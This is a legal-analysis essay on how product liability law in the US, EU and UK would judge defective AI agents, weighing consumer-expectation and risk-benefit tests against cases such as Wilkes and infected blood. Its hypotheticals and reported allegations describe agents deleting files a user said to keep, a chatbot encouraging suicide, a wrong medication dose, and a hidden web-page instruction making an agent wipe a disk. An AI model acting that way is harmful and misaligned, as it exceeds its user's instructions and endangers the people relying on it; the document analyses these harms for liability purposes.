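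Part of the gap comes from classification. Masterman and Viscusi include Arkansas, Indiana, North Dakota and Utah in their fifteen, but Clune lists them separately because their courts tell jurors to apply consumer expectations and also require the plaintiff to prove an alternative design. Clune also counts sixteen jurisdictions that combine risk-utility with that requirement, more than the "few" Sharkey describes. By either count, only a minority of jurisdictions now use the pure consumer expectations test.

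California and Florida matter more than the totals for AI cases because OpenAI has been sued in both. Clune lists Florida among three states that follow *Soule*. In both California and Florida, a plaintiff can use the consumer expectations test only if ordinary people can judge the failure.

### Three failures

Suppose a student uses an agent for coursework, and after months of increasingly personal conversation it encourages the student to die by suicide, and the student does. Jurors don't need engineering knowledge to see that the agent was less safe than people expect a study aid to be. The failure resembles the exploding car, and under *Soule* the maker could not defend the design with expert evidence that its benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors might still need a psychiatrist's evidence on whether the conversations caused the death, but the court declined to rule out the test just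 because causation is technical.

The case is harder if the agent encouraged nothing but failed to notice a danger, as might happen if the student presented the questions as research for a novel. Ordinary people have no shared idea of how reliably software should detect such a pretext, or how many real novelists it may refuse by mistake. A court would probably hear from experts and weigh the risks and benefits.

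The test probably fits best when an agent deletes files that its user told it to keep. After decades of using computers, people assume that a file stays where it is unless someone chooses to remove it, and the user's instruction makes that expectation more definite. Most computer users also know what a recycle bin is for, so it is a familiar safety feature like the grab bar in *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982). In that case, a bus passenger fell during a sharp turn and complained that there was no grab bar within reach. Her testimony and photographs of the bus were enough to put the question to a jury, because everyone knows what a grab bar is for.

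The maker might reply that an agent, like the Model X, is not a normal product. That reply seems weaker here, because Harcourt's injury came from an unusual misuse, while telling software to keep a file is a very ordinary use. The woman who lost her father's photographs has a slightly harder case, since tidying a folder can include removing duplicates. Jurors would need experts to assess any argument about how well software can recognise duplicate scans, but not to understand that the deletion was permanent.

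Suppose an agent prepares a medication schedule for a patient at home. It reads a discharge letter, finds the patient's weight, looks up the drug, checks for interactions and calculates the dose. In one of dozens of steps, it misreads 154 pounds as 154 kilograms, so the dose is 2.2 times what it should be.

After *Harcourt*, the consumer expectations test doesn't apply merely because everyone expects the right dose. The dispute would be about how reliably an agent can keep a figure correct when records are inconsistent, and what another check would have cost. California courts have refused to apply the test to a rare side effect of a drug because consumers know little about how drugs work or how to assess their safety. The courts would probably treat the wrong dose similarly and have jurors apply the risk-benefit test instead.

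Even if the calculation has many steps, a juror could recognise the failure without following any of them if the agent told the patient to take a hundred tablets at once. The relevant expectations also depend on who uses the product. For specialised equipment, *Soule* allows experts from the trade to describe what its users expect, and Clune reports that a Florida court looked to health professionals' expectations of a medical device, not patients'. If a hospital bought the dosing agent, jurors might hear from pharmacists about how much error they expect from it.

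### Masterman and Viscusi's objections

Masterman and Viscusi think that the test fails for complex products because people don't hold the beliefs it requires. A car has about 30,000 parts, and a buyer has at most a general sense of how risky the whole car is. When one part fails, jurors have to turn that general sense into an expectation about the part, and they nearly always decide that consumers expected it to be safe. Similarly, someone who believes that an AI agent "usually gets things right" has no separate belief about how often it misreads a date or emails the wrong person.

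They also object that the standard is too vague for makers to design to. A firm that can't tell whether jurors will decide that consumers expect a lot of safety or only a little may gamble on the lower standard, because precautions cost money. If some consumers expect perfection and others accept a sensible level of risk, the outcome depends on who sits on the jury. Expectations seem especially likely to differ for agents, since a programmer who has watched one break working code will expect different things from someone who has only seen the advertisements.

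Masterman and Viscusi's solution is to ask whether a product raises or lowers a risk, instead of by how much. Let *p₀* be the risk a person faces without the product, *pₑ* the risk they expect with it, and *p* the true risk with it. Under the usual test, a product is defective when *p* > *pₑ*. Under their "specific" version, it is defective only when *pₑ* < *p₀* < *p*, meaning that people bought the product expecting it to reduce a risk that it actually increased.

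Suppose a household has a 2% chance of losing important files in a year and expects a backup agent to cut this to 1%. If the actual risk with the agent is 1.5%, the agent fails the usual test because it is less safe than expected, but passes the specific one because it still reduces the risk. At 3% it fails both. A folder-tidying agent would normally fall outside the specific test, because people don't buy one to reduce the risk of losing files, and courts would apply the risk-utility test instead. The dosing agent could pass the specific test despite the overdose if it made fewer mistakes than the patient would have made alone.

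This version is easier to apply, but an agent would pass even if it cut a risk only slightly when its users expected a tenfold cut. Masterman and Viscusi support their proposal with an experiment in which 128 Vanderbilt undergraduates chose between safe and risky car parts and then judged the makers. The students wanted substantially heavier penalties when a part caused the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent, even though they had been willing to accept that risk beforehand. This is some evidence that people react strongly when a product causes the harm it was meant to prevent, but it is little evidence of how much error they would tolerate from software that handles many kinds of task.

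### Clune's defence

Clune replies that critics underestimate jurors, who already weigh expert evidence in patent and corruption trials. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Trejo* (2017), Ford argued that consumers have no expectations about the strength-to-weight ratio of a car roof. The Supreme Court of Nevada kept the test. Jurors could hear experts and consider the instructions, warnings and advertising before deciding whether the roof protected people less than a reasonable consumer would expect.

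Clune also worries about who can afford to sue. Evidence of an alternative design can add $25,000 or more to the cost of a case, and the maker is much better placed to produce it. That burden could be even heavier with an agent. An outside expert can suggest a confirmation step fairly cheaply, but showing that different training would have prevented an error might require access to the model and a lot of computing power.

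The defence is persuasive about what jurors can understand but less so about what they are supposed to find. If experts have to teach jurors what a well-informed consumer would expect, the jurors are no longer finding what consumers actually expected. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld considers such a standard indistinguishable from risk-utility. Clune answers that jurors judge from the consumer's point of view, not the manufacturer's, but concedes that the difference may often be too subtle to change the result.

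In the wrong-dose case, it could still matter which state's law applies. A Nevada jury could hear the experts and then decide what a reasonable patient would expect, while a California jury would hear much the same evidence and decide whether the maker had proved that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

### Expectations that are too high or too low

A test based on consumer expectations depends on what shapes those expectations. Marketing and agents' fluent language could lead people to expect more from agents than the technology can deliver.

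Marketing is the easier of the two to deal with. *Barker* connected the test to the law of warranty, on the theory that a maker who puts a product on the market implicitly promises it will do its job safely. If a company advertises an agent that can manage a household's paperwork unattended, it seems fair to hold the company to the expectation it created. Nevada's approach lets jurors do this directly.

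An agent's fluency can lead users to trust it even when its maker has promised nothing. When a person explains a medication schedule clearly and confidently, listeners have some reason to think that the person understands it. A language model can write a wrong schedule just as fluently. Trusting it is a natural mistake, but *Soule* protects only expectations that are reasonable and widely accepted. In a 1986 case, a woman believed that her breast implants would last a lifetime without leaking. She lost after surgeons testified that some failures were to be expected. A court could treat trust in fluent text the same way. But if a maker knows that its agent's manner leads people to overestimate it, and keeps that manner because it sells, the maker has a weak argument that their trust is unreasonable.

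Expectations can also fall. People who see agents make mistakes every week may come to regard those mistakes as normal, and a product passes the test if it is no more dangerous than people expect. If users expect an agent to delete the wrong file once in 100,000 tasks and it does so once in 10,000, the agent is defective. If a few years of bad experience lead users to expect one wrong deletion in 1,000 tasks, the same agent passes, and its maker could let the rate of wrong deletions rise almost tenfold before it failed.

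Masterman and Viscusi's economic model of products in general supports the same conclusion. In the model, precautions cost money and buyers respond only to the safety they expect, so a profit-maximising firm never makes a product safer than buyers expect. If careless competitors had lowered those expectations, a careful maker would gain nothing in court by exceeding them.

One response is that people who know about a risk and buy the product anyway have accepted it, perhaps for a lower price. This is reasonable for liquor, because the alcohol people want is also what makes it dangerous. The argument is weaker for an agent whose errors a cheap safeguard would prevent, particularly if no competitor offers a safer one. It doesn't apply to people who never chose the agent, such as someone whose private records it emails to a stranger.

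Under the second part of the *Barker* test, a product that meets everyone's low expectations is still defective if its design carries excessive preventable danger. States that use only the classic consumer expectations test lack this protection, so falling expectations would do the most harm there.

The effect may also be narrower than it appears. Someone who knows that chatbots invent quotations does not therefore expect one to encourage suicide or delete a file it was told to keep. Users familiar with chatbots are more likely to expect wrong bookings and muddled summaries, and product liability seldom covers the financial losses these cause. Surveys are needed to find out how far users' expectations have changed.

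### How chatbot complaints use the test

Plaintiffs' lawyers have mostly avoided relying on one theory. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) summarises *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, which Zane Shamblin's parents filed in Los Angeles in November 2025 after their 23-year-old son's suicide. They allege both that ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect and that its risks outweighed its benefits when safer designs were feasible. After *Harcourt*, pleading both looks prudent, because a plaintiff who gives up the risk-benefit claim has no fallback if the judge decides that consumers have no usable expectation.

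The Shamblins allege that ChatGPT praised their son's preparations, repeatedly asked whether he was ready, and displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no human was there. These allegations suit the consumer expectations test because jurors can compare that conduct with their own sense of what a chatbot should do. The proposed alternatives, such as ending conversations about self-harm and escalating crises more reliably, raise questions of feasibility and cost that belong under the risk-benefit test.

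A California trial court rejected both tests for social media in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. It dismissed the product claims partly because everyone uses social media differently, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. That reasoning could extend to agents, since every user gives them different tasks. SCOCAblog, which favours product liability for platforms, answers that people see different content but use the same design features, which jurors can judge. That answer works at least as well for agents, because an agent that can permanently delete files without asking can do so whether the user wants a tidy folder or a tax return. The plaintiffs still won in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, but that claim required them to prove carelessness.

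## What safety is a person "entitled to expect" under EU and UK law?

Under EU and UK law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court decides what that is. A claim over the deleted photographs would therefore not depend on what users actually expect of agents. Someone who trusts an agent completely has the same protection as someone who assumes it will make mistakes.

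In *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited*, the High Court judge Hickinbottom (2016) used an example from spinal surgery to explain the difference between what people expect and what they are entitled to expect. A patient agrees to an operation after hearing that it carries a 1% risk of paralysis. If asked, the patient would probably say they don't expect to be paralysed. But they are not entitled to expect that it won't happen, because they know of the risk and the surgeon hasn't guaranteed the result.

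This standard should weaken less than the American one if people get used to bad agents. Even if agents had regularly deleted the wrong files for years, a court could find that users were entitled to better. The protection is incomplete, though, because courts also consider how widely the public knows about a risk.

The legal scholar Jane Stapleton, whom Hickinbottom quotes, calls the definition of defect circular at best and empty at worst, because it should settle how much safety people can demand but only restates the question. Lawyers who reviewed the rules for the European Commission in 2003 considered a fuller definition, but worried that it would restrict judges too much. They expected case law to supply the missing detail, but in 2016 Hickinbottom found that it had not.

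### The circumstances in Article 7

The EU kept the "entitled to expect" test in its new directive. Under Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including nine that the article lists. The test concerns safety rather than usefulness, so an agent that organizes files badly is not defective for that reason, but it might be if it destroys files in the process.

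The list starts with how the maker presents the product, including its design and instructions, so advertising can raise the standard, as it can in the US. Warnings count too, but they can't make an otherwise defective product safe, according to recital 31, one of the directive's explanatory paragraphs.

Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The European Parliament and Council give the examples of a machine operator who loses concentration and the foreseeable behaviour of children. An agent can similarly ask for approval so often that its user starts clicking "yes" without reading. A maker that relies on a confirmation step should therefore expect some users to stop paying attention to it.

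Another circumstance is the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. This covers an agent that stores notes about its user or gains new tools. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. The articles still require a defect, and recitals only help courts interpret them, although recital 32 read literally comes close to imposing liability for any unexpected behaviour that causes harm.

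Agents also depend heavily on other products, such as email accounts, payment systems and thermostats, and courts must take those products' foreseeable effects into account. The European Law Institute reads this requirement as covering protection against corrupt data from other software. A cybersecurity weakness can also be a defect, and the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming a third party who exploited it. This rule would apply if a hidden instruction on a web page caused a defective agent to wipe a disk.

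The date used to judge safety could matter more for agents than for most products. A court normally applies the standard of safety from when the product came onto the market. If the manufacturer keeps control after that, the court can instead apply the standard from when that control ended, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. An agent that runs on its manufacturer's servers stays under the manufacturer's control, so a court would presumably apply the standard from the day of the accident. The manufacturer also cannot escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect.

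Article 7 limits this effect by providing that a product is not defective for the sole reason that a better one exists, or that the maker has since improved it. GPT-6 Astra had fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's office tests, but that alone would not make the older model defective. Because of the words "sole reason", an injured person could still argue that it was defective if they had more evidence, for example that the maker knew of a one-line instruction that prevented most of the errors and didn't add it.

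The last two circumstances depend on who the product is for and what it is for. Courts must consider the specific needs of the intended users, and the European Law Institute concludes that software for children or other vulnerable people should be safer than software for the average adult. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so also counts. A smoke alarm is the standard example of such a product, and an agent that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations seems to be another, but an agent that pays bills is not.

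An injured person still has to prove the defect, but the directive makes this easier when the technology is complicated. The court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, even after the maker has disclosed its evidence. The maker can then rebut that presumption. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. This would help the woman with the lost photographs to show what went wrong inside the agent. It would help her much less to establish how safe the agent had to be, which is a matter of judgement.

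### Which agents and which countries

The directive covers products that come onto the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original start date was a day later, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that it has been corrected. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which didn't mention software.

An agent that launched in October 2026 therefore starts out under the old rules, but a later substantial modification may bring it under the new ones, because such a modification counts as putting a new product on the market, even if the maker delivers it through an update. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it increases or changes the risk and alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee. Replacing the language model inside an agent could easily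 meet this definition, although the maker might argue that it had planned for such replacements from the start.

EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many were running late. In late summer, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more countries had draft legislation, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

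In Germany, Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, later announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the Bundestag had passed the law that week. Austria is further behind. Its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

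These delays could affect individual claims, because a directive does not by itself let a person sue a private company. Until a country passes its own law, its courts must interpret existing rules in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. Two people who buy the same agent on the same day in Berlin and Vienna may therefore have different rights for a while.

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old directive. It calls a product defective if its safety "is not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is doubtful whether it covers an agent used over the internet. The Law Commission of England and Wales took on a review of the Act in 2025, but any change would need legislation. CMS's *Transposition Time* explains that Northern Ireland, however, has to implement the new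 directive by the same deadline as the EU countries, which leaves the UK with two sets of rules.

The older British and European cases remain useful under both, because the central phrase has barely changed. Several concern products that everyone in the industry knew would sometimes fail.

### Infected blood

*A v National Blood Authority* (2001) is the most favourable of these cases for someone injured by an agent. The claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that roughly 1–3% of donated blood carried the infection, but for much of the period no test could show which bags were affected. The authorities that supplied the blood argued that nobody is entitled to expect the impossible.

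The judge, Michael Burton, ruled for the claimants. As Hickinbottom describes the reasoning, Burton first identified the virus as the harmful characteristic, then asked whether the product was "standard", meaning that it performed as its producer intended. An infected bag was non-standard because it was less safe than the rest, most of which were clean. For a non-standard product, Burton did not consider whether the producer could have avoided the risk or whether the benefits of blood outweighed it.

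If people had known and accepted that some transfused blood was infected, they would not have been entitled to expect clean blood every time. But doctors had rarely mentioned the risk to patients, and a few newspaper cuttings did not show that the public understood it.

The authorities also relied on a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. Burton held that the defence protects a producer only while a risk is unknown. Once the producer knows that some units are dangerous, it is liable for the harm they cause, even if it can't tell which units they are.

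An agent's maker is in a similar position. It knows that some runs will go wrong and often publishes a figure for how many, but it can't tell in advance which ones. The new directive keeps the defence, though Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. On Burton's reading, the defence would do little against a claim about deleted files, since developers have been testing for destructive actions for some time. It might still cover a kind of failure that no one had seen or thought to look for.

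### A broken hip stem

Hickinbottom reached a very different result in *Wilkes*. Anthony Wilkes, a builder who weighed 123 kg, received an artificial hip in January 2007. Three years later, its steel stem snapped at the neck as he was walking out of his kitchen. Stress had concentrated in the grooves of a thread machined around the neck. Wilkes argued that people were entitled to expect a stem to last ten to fifteen years, and that simple changes to the thread would have made the stem stronger.

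By mid-2016 the maker had sold nearly 133,000 stems of this type and received 26 reports of fractures, six of them at the neck. The judgment gives the overall rate as 0.195%, which is ten times too high. The correct figure is about 0.02%, or one stem in 5,100. Hickinbottom found no defect even with the higher figure. The true lifetime rate may be somewhat higher than 0.02%, because many stems were still in use and not every fracture leads to a complaint.

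Several things counted in the maker's favour. The stem met every mandatory standard, and the maker had tested it for up to twice as many load cycles as the standard required, at a higher load. A regulator had found it acceptably safe, which Hickinbottom treated as powerful evidence but not a complete defence. The instructions warned surgeons about fractures and mentioned excess weight as a risk factor. The consequences of a fracture were also fairly limited, although it meant another operation.

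Hickinbottom was also unconvinced that the thread was a mistake. It did little for the metal head that Wilkes had, but ceramic heads need a roughened neck or they may shatter. Using the same stem for both kinds of head meant that a surgeon could not put a ceramic head on the wrong stem by accident. A thicker neck might have required removing more bone. In Hickinbottom's view, a judge has to consider a design as a whole, and improving one feature can make another worse.

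Hickinbottom also criticised Burton's approach. He considered it circular to look for the cause of an injury before deciding whether the product was defective, and thought the division into standard and non-standard products was unnecessary and potentially dangerous. Wilkes's own lawyer had shown how easily a claimant might exploit that division. The design allowed the grooves at the neck a radius of 0.05 to 0.1 mm. The lawyer suggested that Wilkes's stem might have been at the bottom of that range and others at the top, which would make Wilkes's stem non-standard and stop the judge from considering the benefits of the design.

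Most of the reasons the hip stem was found not defective don't apply to a general-purpose agent. No regulator examines its design file and certifies it as acceptably safe for tasks such as tidying folders, and no intermediary like the surgeon explains the risks to the user. The maker could still argue that the design should be judged as a whole. An agent that asks permission for every action is safer but much less useful, and a user who has to approve every action may stop checking them.

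### Comparing failure rates

*Gee v DePuy* (2018) concerned another artificial hip, with a metal ball in a metal socket. About 300 people sued because metal debris had damaged the tissue around the joint. They argued that the tendency to shed debris was the defect. The judge, Geraldine Andrews, disagreed. Every artificial hip wears and some patients react badly to the particles, and she reasoned that a normal feature of a product can't be a defect just because it sometimes does harm.

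Andrews asked instead whether the hip was materially more likely to fail within ten years than the established hips available when it came onto the market. The claimants could not prove that it was. The statistics were hard to interpret, partly because bad publicity about metal hips had made surgeons quicker to replace them. In 2022 the UK Supreme Court rejected a similar Scottish claim for lack of statistical proof, even though the maker had withdrawn the product.

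A similar comparison would be attractive for agents because it makes a vague entitlement measurable. But the result would depend on which products the court used for comparison. If it compared an agent only with other agents of the same period, every product could pass even if the whole industry were equally careless. Andrews did not limit the comparison to other metal-on-metal hips. By the same reasoning, the woman who lost her photographs might ask the court to compare her agent with ordinary duplicate-finding software, which usually moves files to a recycle bin.

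The EU's Court of Justice dealt with failure rates in *Boston Scientific* (2015). A pacemaker manufacturer had discovered that a seal could deteriorate and drain the battery early, which made failure 17 to 20 times as likely as normal. It recommended replacing the devices. German health insurers paid for the operations and wanted the money back, but nobody had shown that the pacemakers removed were faulty.

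The court held that patients with pacemakers are entitled to a particularly high level of safety because they are vulnerable and depend on the device to stay alive. If a product belongs to a series with a potential defect, a court may therefore treat it as defective without examining it. The new directive's recitals repeat this point, so it applies to any suitable product, not only pacemakers.

Every copy of an agent runs the same software, so in an obvious sense they all belong to one series. If one user proves that a version of an agent is defective because it can erase a disk without asking, other users of that version should not have to prove it again. The ruling involved a failure rate 17 times the normal one, which was easily enough to make the series suspect, but it doesn't settle how high the rate has to be.

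### A condom, a cherry stone and an airbag

In *Richardson v LRC Products* (2000), a woman became pregnant after a condom burst. She argued that ozone had weakened the rubber before it left the factory, but the judge found that the damage had probably happened later. The condom's failure alone was not enough to show that it was defective, because condoms sometimes burst for no known reason, no manufacturer had promised otherwise, and people know that no contraceptive works every time.

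Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar view in March 2009, in the case of a customer who had broken a tooth on a stone in a cherry pastry. The court reasoned that cherries have stones and that a baker could remove the risk completely only by inspecting every cherry, which would cost far too much for a danger that was neither hidden nor severe. Customers were therefore not entitled to expect certainty that the pastry contained no stones.

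Three months later the same court considered a case in which a driver hit potholes, the side airbags went off without a collision, and the driver later suffered a stroke. The lower court had rejected the claim, but the Federal Court of Justice sent it back because the danger was serious enough that the lower court should have looked more closely at what the manufacturer could have done. A carmaker has to use the safety measures that are technically possible and reasonable, considering the size of the risk, the cost and the effect on the product's usefulness. If a serious danger remains, it has to consider whether it may sell the product at all and, if so, warn people.

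An airbag is more like an agent than a cherry is, because it activates on its own, activating by mistake can do as much harm as failing to activate, and preventing mistaken activations may make it less likely to activate in a crash. The German ruling suggests that a court would not accept "these systems sometimes misfire" as an answer. The maker would have to explain which sensors, checks or confirmation steps were available and why it left them out.

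### What separates the cases

| Case | Was the risk known? | Could the maker avoid it? | What harm did it threaten? | Did the unit differ from others? | Was it defective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected blood | By doctors, not the public | Not for much of the period | Serious liver disease | Yes | Yes |
| Hip stem (*Wilkes*) | By surgeons | Only with other drawbacks | Another operation | No | No |
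| Metal hip (*Gee*) | By surgeons, in part | Not entirely | Tissue damage and another operation | No | No |
| Condom | By everyone | Not entirely | Unwanted pregnancy | Not at the factory, as far as anyone could show | No |
| Pacemaker | Not when doctors implanted it | Probably | Death | Possibly | A court may say so |
| Cherry stone | By everyone | Only at great cost | A broken tooth | Yes | No |
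| Airbag | By the industry | The lower court had to find out | Severe injury | No | Left open |

No single column explains the results. The infected blood and the cherry pastry were both bad units among good ones, and the risk was hard to avoid in both cases, but the courts found only the blood defective. The cases still differ in two ways. Everybody knows that cherries have stones, and a broken tooth is much less serious than liver disease.

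Agents' makers would probably argue most often that the public already knows AI makes mistakes. But this knowledge has to be fairly specific to matter. Most people in the 1980s presumably knew that medical treatment carries risks, but that didn't mean they accepted hepatitis C. Similarly, someone who knows that chatbots get dates wrong has not accepted that an agent may erase a folder.

It is less clear how much doctors' knowledge should count. Doctors knew about the infected blood and surgeons knew about the hip fractures, yet Burton and Hickinbottom drew opposite conclusions about whether that knowledge mattered. Hickinbottom thought no one could credibly argue that a court should ignore the expert who chooses a device for a patient. On his view, pharmacists' knowledge would matter if a hospital used an agent to prepare medication schedules, but if a patient used the same agent on their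 phone, there would be no expert whose knowledge could count.

How easily the maker could have avoided the harm depends on the error. A recycle bin, which costs almost nothing and has been familiar for decades, would have prevented the loss of the photographs. Misreading 154 pounds as 154 kilograms is harder to rule out, although a check for implausible weights would catch many such mistakes. Encouraging a suicidal student falls between these two in difficulty. A maker can train the model against it and add filters, but the model has many chances to fail in a long conversation. If the maker could do nothing more, the result might depend on whether the court preferred Burton's approach or Hickinbottom's.

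According to Hickinbottom, the greater the potential loss, the smaller the acceptable chance of it. This may explain more of the difference between the blood and hip rulings than either judge's theory does, because infected blood was more dangerous than a broken hip stem and at least 50 times as common.

The hip's 0.02% is the share of stems that broke over years of use, whereas developers usually measure agents' errors per task or per turn, so the figure can't be used directly as an allowance for agents. Someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day for three years, as long as Wilkes's hip lasted, gives it almost 11,000 tasks. For this person to face the same 0.02% chance of one serious error, the agent could make such an error only about once in 55 million tasks. A court might well accept a higher rate for lost files, because another hip operation is worse than most things that go wrong with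 a folder, but it might require a lower rate for fatal overdoses.

The last point, whether the harmful unit differed from the others, is the hardest to apply to agents. If the unit is a copy of the software, the copy that deleted the photographs was the same as everyone else's, and the case looks like *Wilkes*. If the unit is a single run, the deletion looks more like an infected bag, because it was one bad result from a process that mostly gives good ones, and nobody could have identified it beforehand. The first view fits the directive better, because the maker puts software on the market, not individual runs. The choice matters less under Hickinbottom's flexible approach, but a court that followed Burton would have to make it first.

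### Whether courts may weigh risks against benefits

These cases involve a dispute about whether European courts may weigh a product's risks against its benefits, as American courts do under the risk-utility test. Article 7 doesn't mention cost or benefit or require a safer alternative design, but it doesn't exclude these considerations, since courts must consider "all circumstances".

Hickinbottom argues that some weighing is unavoidable because safety is relative. No effective medicine is free of risk, and nobody would call an ordinary car defective for lacking bulletproof glass. In *Bogle v McDonald's* (2002), people who had scalded themselves with hot drinks argued that the restaurant should have served the drinks cooler. The judge accepted Burton's view that avoidability is irrelevant, but still did some weighing when rejecting the claim. The judge's reason was that customers want their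 coffee hot and know that it can burn them.

The argument against weighing costs and benefits is that it brings negligence back in. Strict liability should depend on the condition of the product, but a judge who asks what a safer design would have cost soon starts asking whether the maker made a sensible decision. Weighing can also leave the few people injured by a useful product to bear the losses themselves. Transfusions saved many lives, and the patients who caught hepatitis C would have received no compensation if that benefit had counted against them. Burton's ruling made the supplier pay, and the supplier could spread the cost across everyone who benefited.

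Burton and Hickinbottom were both High Court judges, so neither ruling binds other judges of that court. In *Gee*, Andrews largely followed Hickinbottom, and the German court in the airbag case openly weighed costs and benefits. The European Law Institute expects the dispute to continue until the EU's Court of Justice resolves it.

The dispute hardly matters for an agent without a recycle bin, because the safeguard costs little and the harm is permanent, so the design does badly on either approach. It matters more for errors that remain after every reasonable check, such as a wrong dose. On Hickinbottom's approach, a court could find that an agent with few such errors and large benefits was as safe as people were entitled to expect. A judge who refused to weigh the errors against the benefits would ask only whether the public had knowingly accepted that some patients would get the wrong dose.

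### The threshold for software

The European Law Institute sees some merit in both positions. On one possible reading of Article 7, a claimant does not have to show that the maker could have written the software differently. The court would ask only whether the risk exists and whether people can reasonably expect it not to exist. This would spare claimants an expensive argument about code and training, especially in machine learning cases, where there may be no faulty line of code to identify.

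The institute advises caution with this reading. A defect in a traditional product is an exception, whereas errors in software seem to be constant and largely unavoidable. If every harmful error showed a defect, all software would be defective and its makers would have to guarantee its performance, which the directive doesn't require. Courts therefore have to find a threshold of legitimate expectation that allows some errors, and the institute expects this to be particularly difficult while the technology is changing quickly.

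Like the theorem about hallucination, the claim that mistakes are unavoidable applies to software as a whole, not to any particular mistake or the damage it causes. Whether a wrong command destroys the only copy of a photograph depends on the permissions, backups and confirmation steps around the model, most of which the maker controls.

The institute does not propose an acceptable failure rate. It leaves the national courts to decide whether people are entitled to a chatbot that never encourages suicide, or to a skin cancer app that never misses a tumour. There is no good reason for a chatbot to encourage suicide, so a court could reasonably set the acceptable rate at or very near zero. The answer could differ for a cancer app, because missing fewer tumours means raising more false alarms, and even good dermatologists miss some tumours.

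The Court of Justice can tell national judges how to interpret Article 7, but it will not apply the article to a particular agent. Courts in Germany and Hungary could set different thresholds for the same software until a body of rulings builds up. To speed this up, the directive requires countries to publish the final judgments of their higher courts, which the European Commission will collect in a public database.

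## Is one harmful act a defect, or is the agent's whole record judged?

A court can apply a threshold for acceptable error to a single run or to the agent's whole record. It could ask whether software should ever do what the agent did when it deleted the woman's photographs, or whether the agent deletes the wrong files too often, judging by every folder it has tidied.

If each harmful act is judged on its own, the deletion is a malfunction, meaning that the product failed to do what it was evidently meant to do. The maker then pays damages every time, as it would for a bottle that explodes. If the agent's whole record is judged instead, an agent with a good enough record isn't defective, and the woman gets no compensation.

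The choice matters most for residual error. Suppose an agent with every reasonable safeguard still destroys data worth $2,000 once in 100,000 tasks. Over a billion tasks, 10,000 people lose $20 million between them. If the maker has to pay, it can recover the money by charging two cents more per task; otherwise, each person bears the $2,000 loss.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that AI makers should pay for the harm their systems cause. Companies that don't pay feel freer to take risks, and at present they mostly pay only if a victim can prove that some well-established precaution would have helped. Many tort scholars reach a similar conclusion, according to an abstract by the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld on LexBlog. They think AI systems are so opaque that victims will usually be unable to prove carelessness or a defect, so the business should cover all the injuries and insure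 itself against them. Geistfeld considers this reasoning biased towards strict liability.

### The perfection tax

In July 2026 Geistfeld argued that American law may already have the unintended effect of making some AI developers pay every time harm occurs. The argument concerns guardrails, measures such as filters, confirmation steps and trained refusals that are meant to stop harmful outputs or actions.

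Lawyers widely assume that strict liability developed to deal with manufacturing defects, such as a crack in a bottle, where the product departs from its design and therefore from what the maker evidently intended. Nearly all malfunctions in physical products come from manufacturing defects, so the Restatement (Third) also treats malfunctions as departures from the maker's evident intention. This seemed to make a separate consumer expectations test redundant.

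The definition works for an airbag. Its maker intends it to inflate under certain physical conditions. If it follows that specification and a passenger is still hurt, it hasn't malfunctioned. Geistfeld thinks AI guardrails are different because developers typically code them as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The maker therefore intends the safe outcome itself. If the harm still happens, the guardrail has malfunctioned and the maker is strictly liable, even if the maker was careful and nobody could have prevented the failure. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax", because it penalises measures that reduce harm without eliminating it.

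Suppose that over a million tasks, an agent without a certain guardrail would destroy ten people's files, costing each of them $10,000. The guardrail costs $20,000 and prevents nine of the ten losses, so it is well worth installing. A maker that installs it pays $20,000 for the guardrail and $10,000 for the one loss that occurs when it malfunctions. If the maker leaves it out, the victims can't point to a malfunction and have to prove a design defect instead. If their chance of winning is *q*, the maker expects to pay *q* × $100,000. Installing the guardrail therefore saves the maker money only if *q* is above 30%. If the maker weren't liable for the remaining loss, the threshold would be 20%.

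The tax in this example is $10,000. It exists because the law treats a maker with a guardrail differently from one without, not because of strict liability itself. If the maker had to pay for every lost file in either case, leaving out the guardrail would cost the maker $100,000, while installing it would cost only $30,000. The tax hardly matters for a guardrail as cheap and familiar as a recycle bin, because victims would probably win in court if it were missing. It would mostly discourage new or expensive guardrails that courts would not yet expect a maker to have.

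Geistfeld's description of guardrails fits trained refusals better than confirmation steps, even though nobody codes a trained refusal. A confirmation step is ordinary code with a definite trigger, much like an airbag. For example, it may make the agent ask the user before running a "delete" command. If the agent asks and the user approves, the guardrail has worked as the maker intended. *All Agents Created Equal?* explains that developers can use machine learning instead of writing out a system's behaviour explicitly. A trained refusal may therefore have no detailed specification to compare the result with, which would leave the goal as the only intention a court can find.

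A filter falls in between. It typically scores how harmful each message seems and blocks those that score above a threshold the maker chooses. A lower threshold blocks more harmful messages but also more harmless ones. If the maker chose a threshold knowing it would miss 2% of harmful messages, it is hard to say that the maker intended to catch them all.

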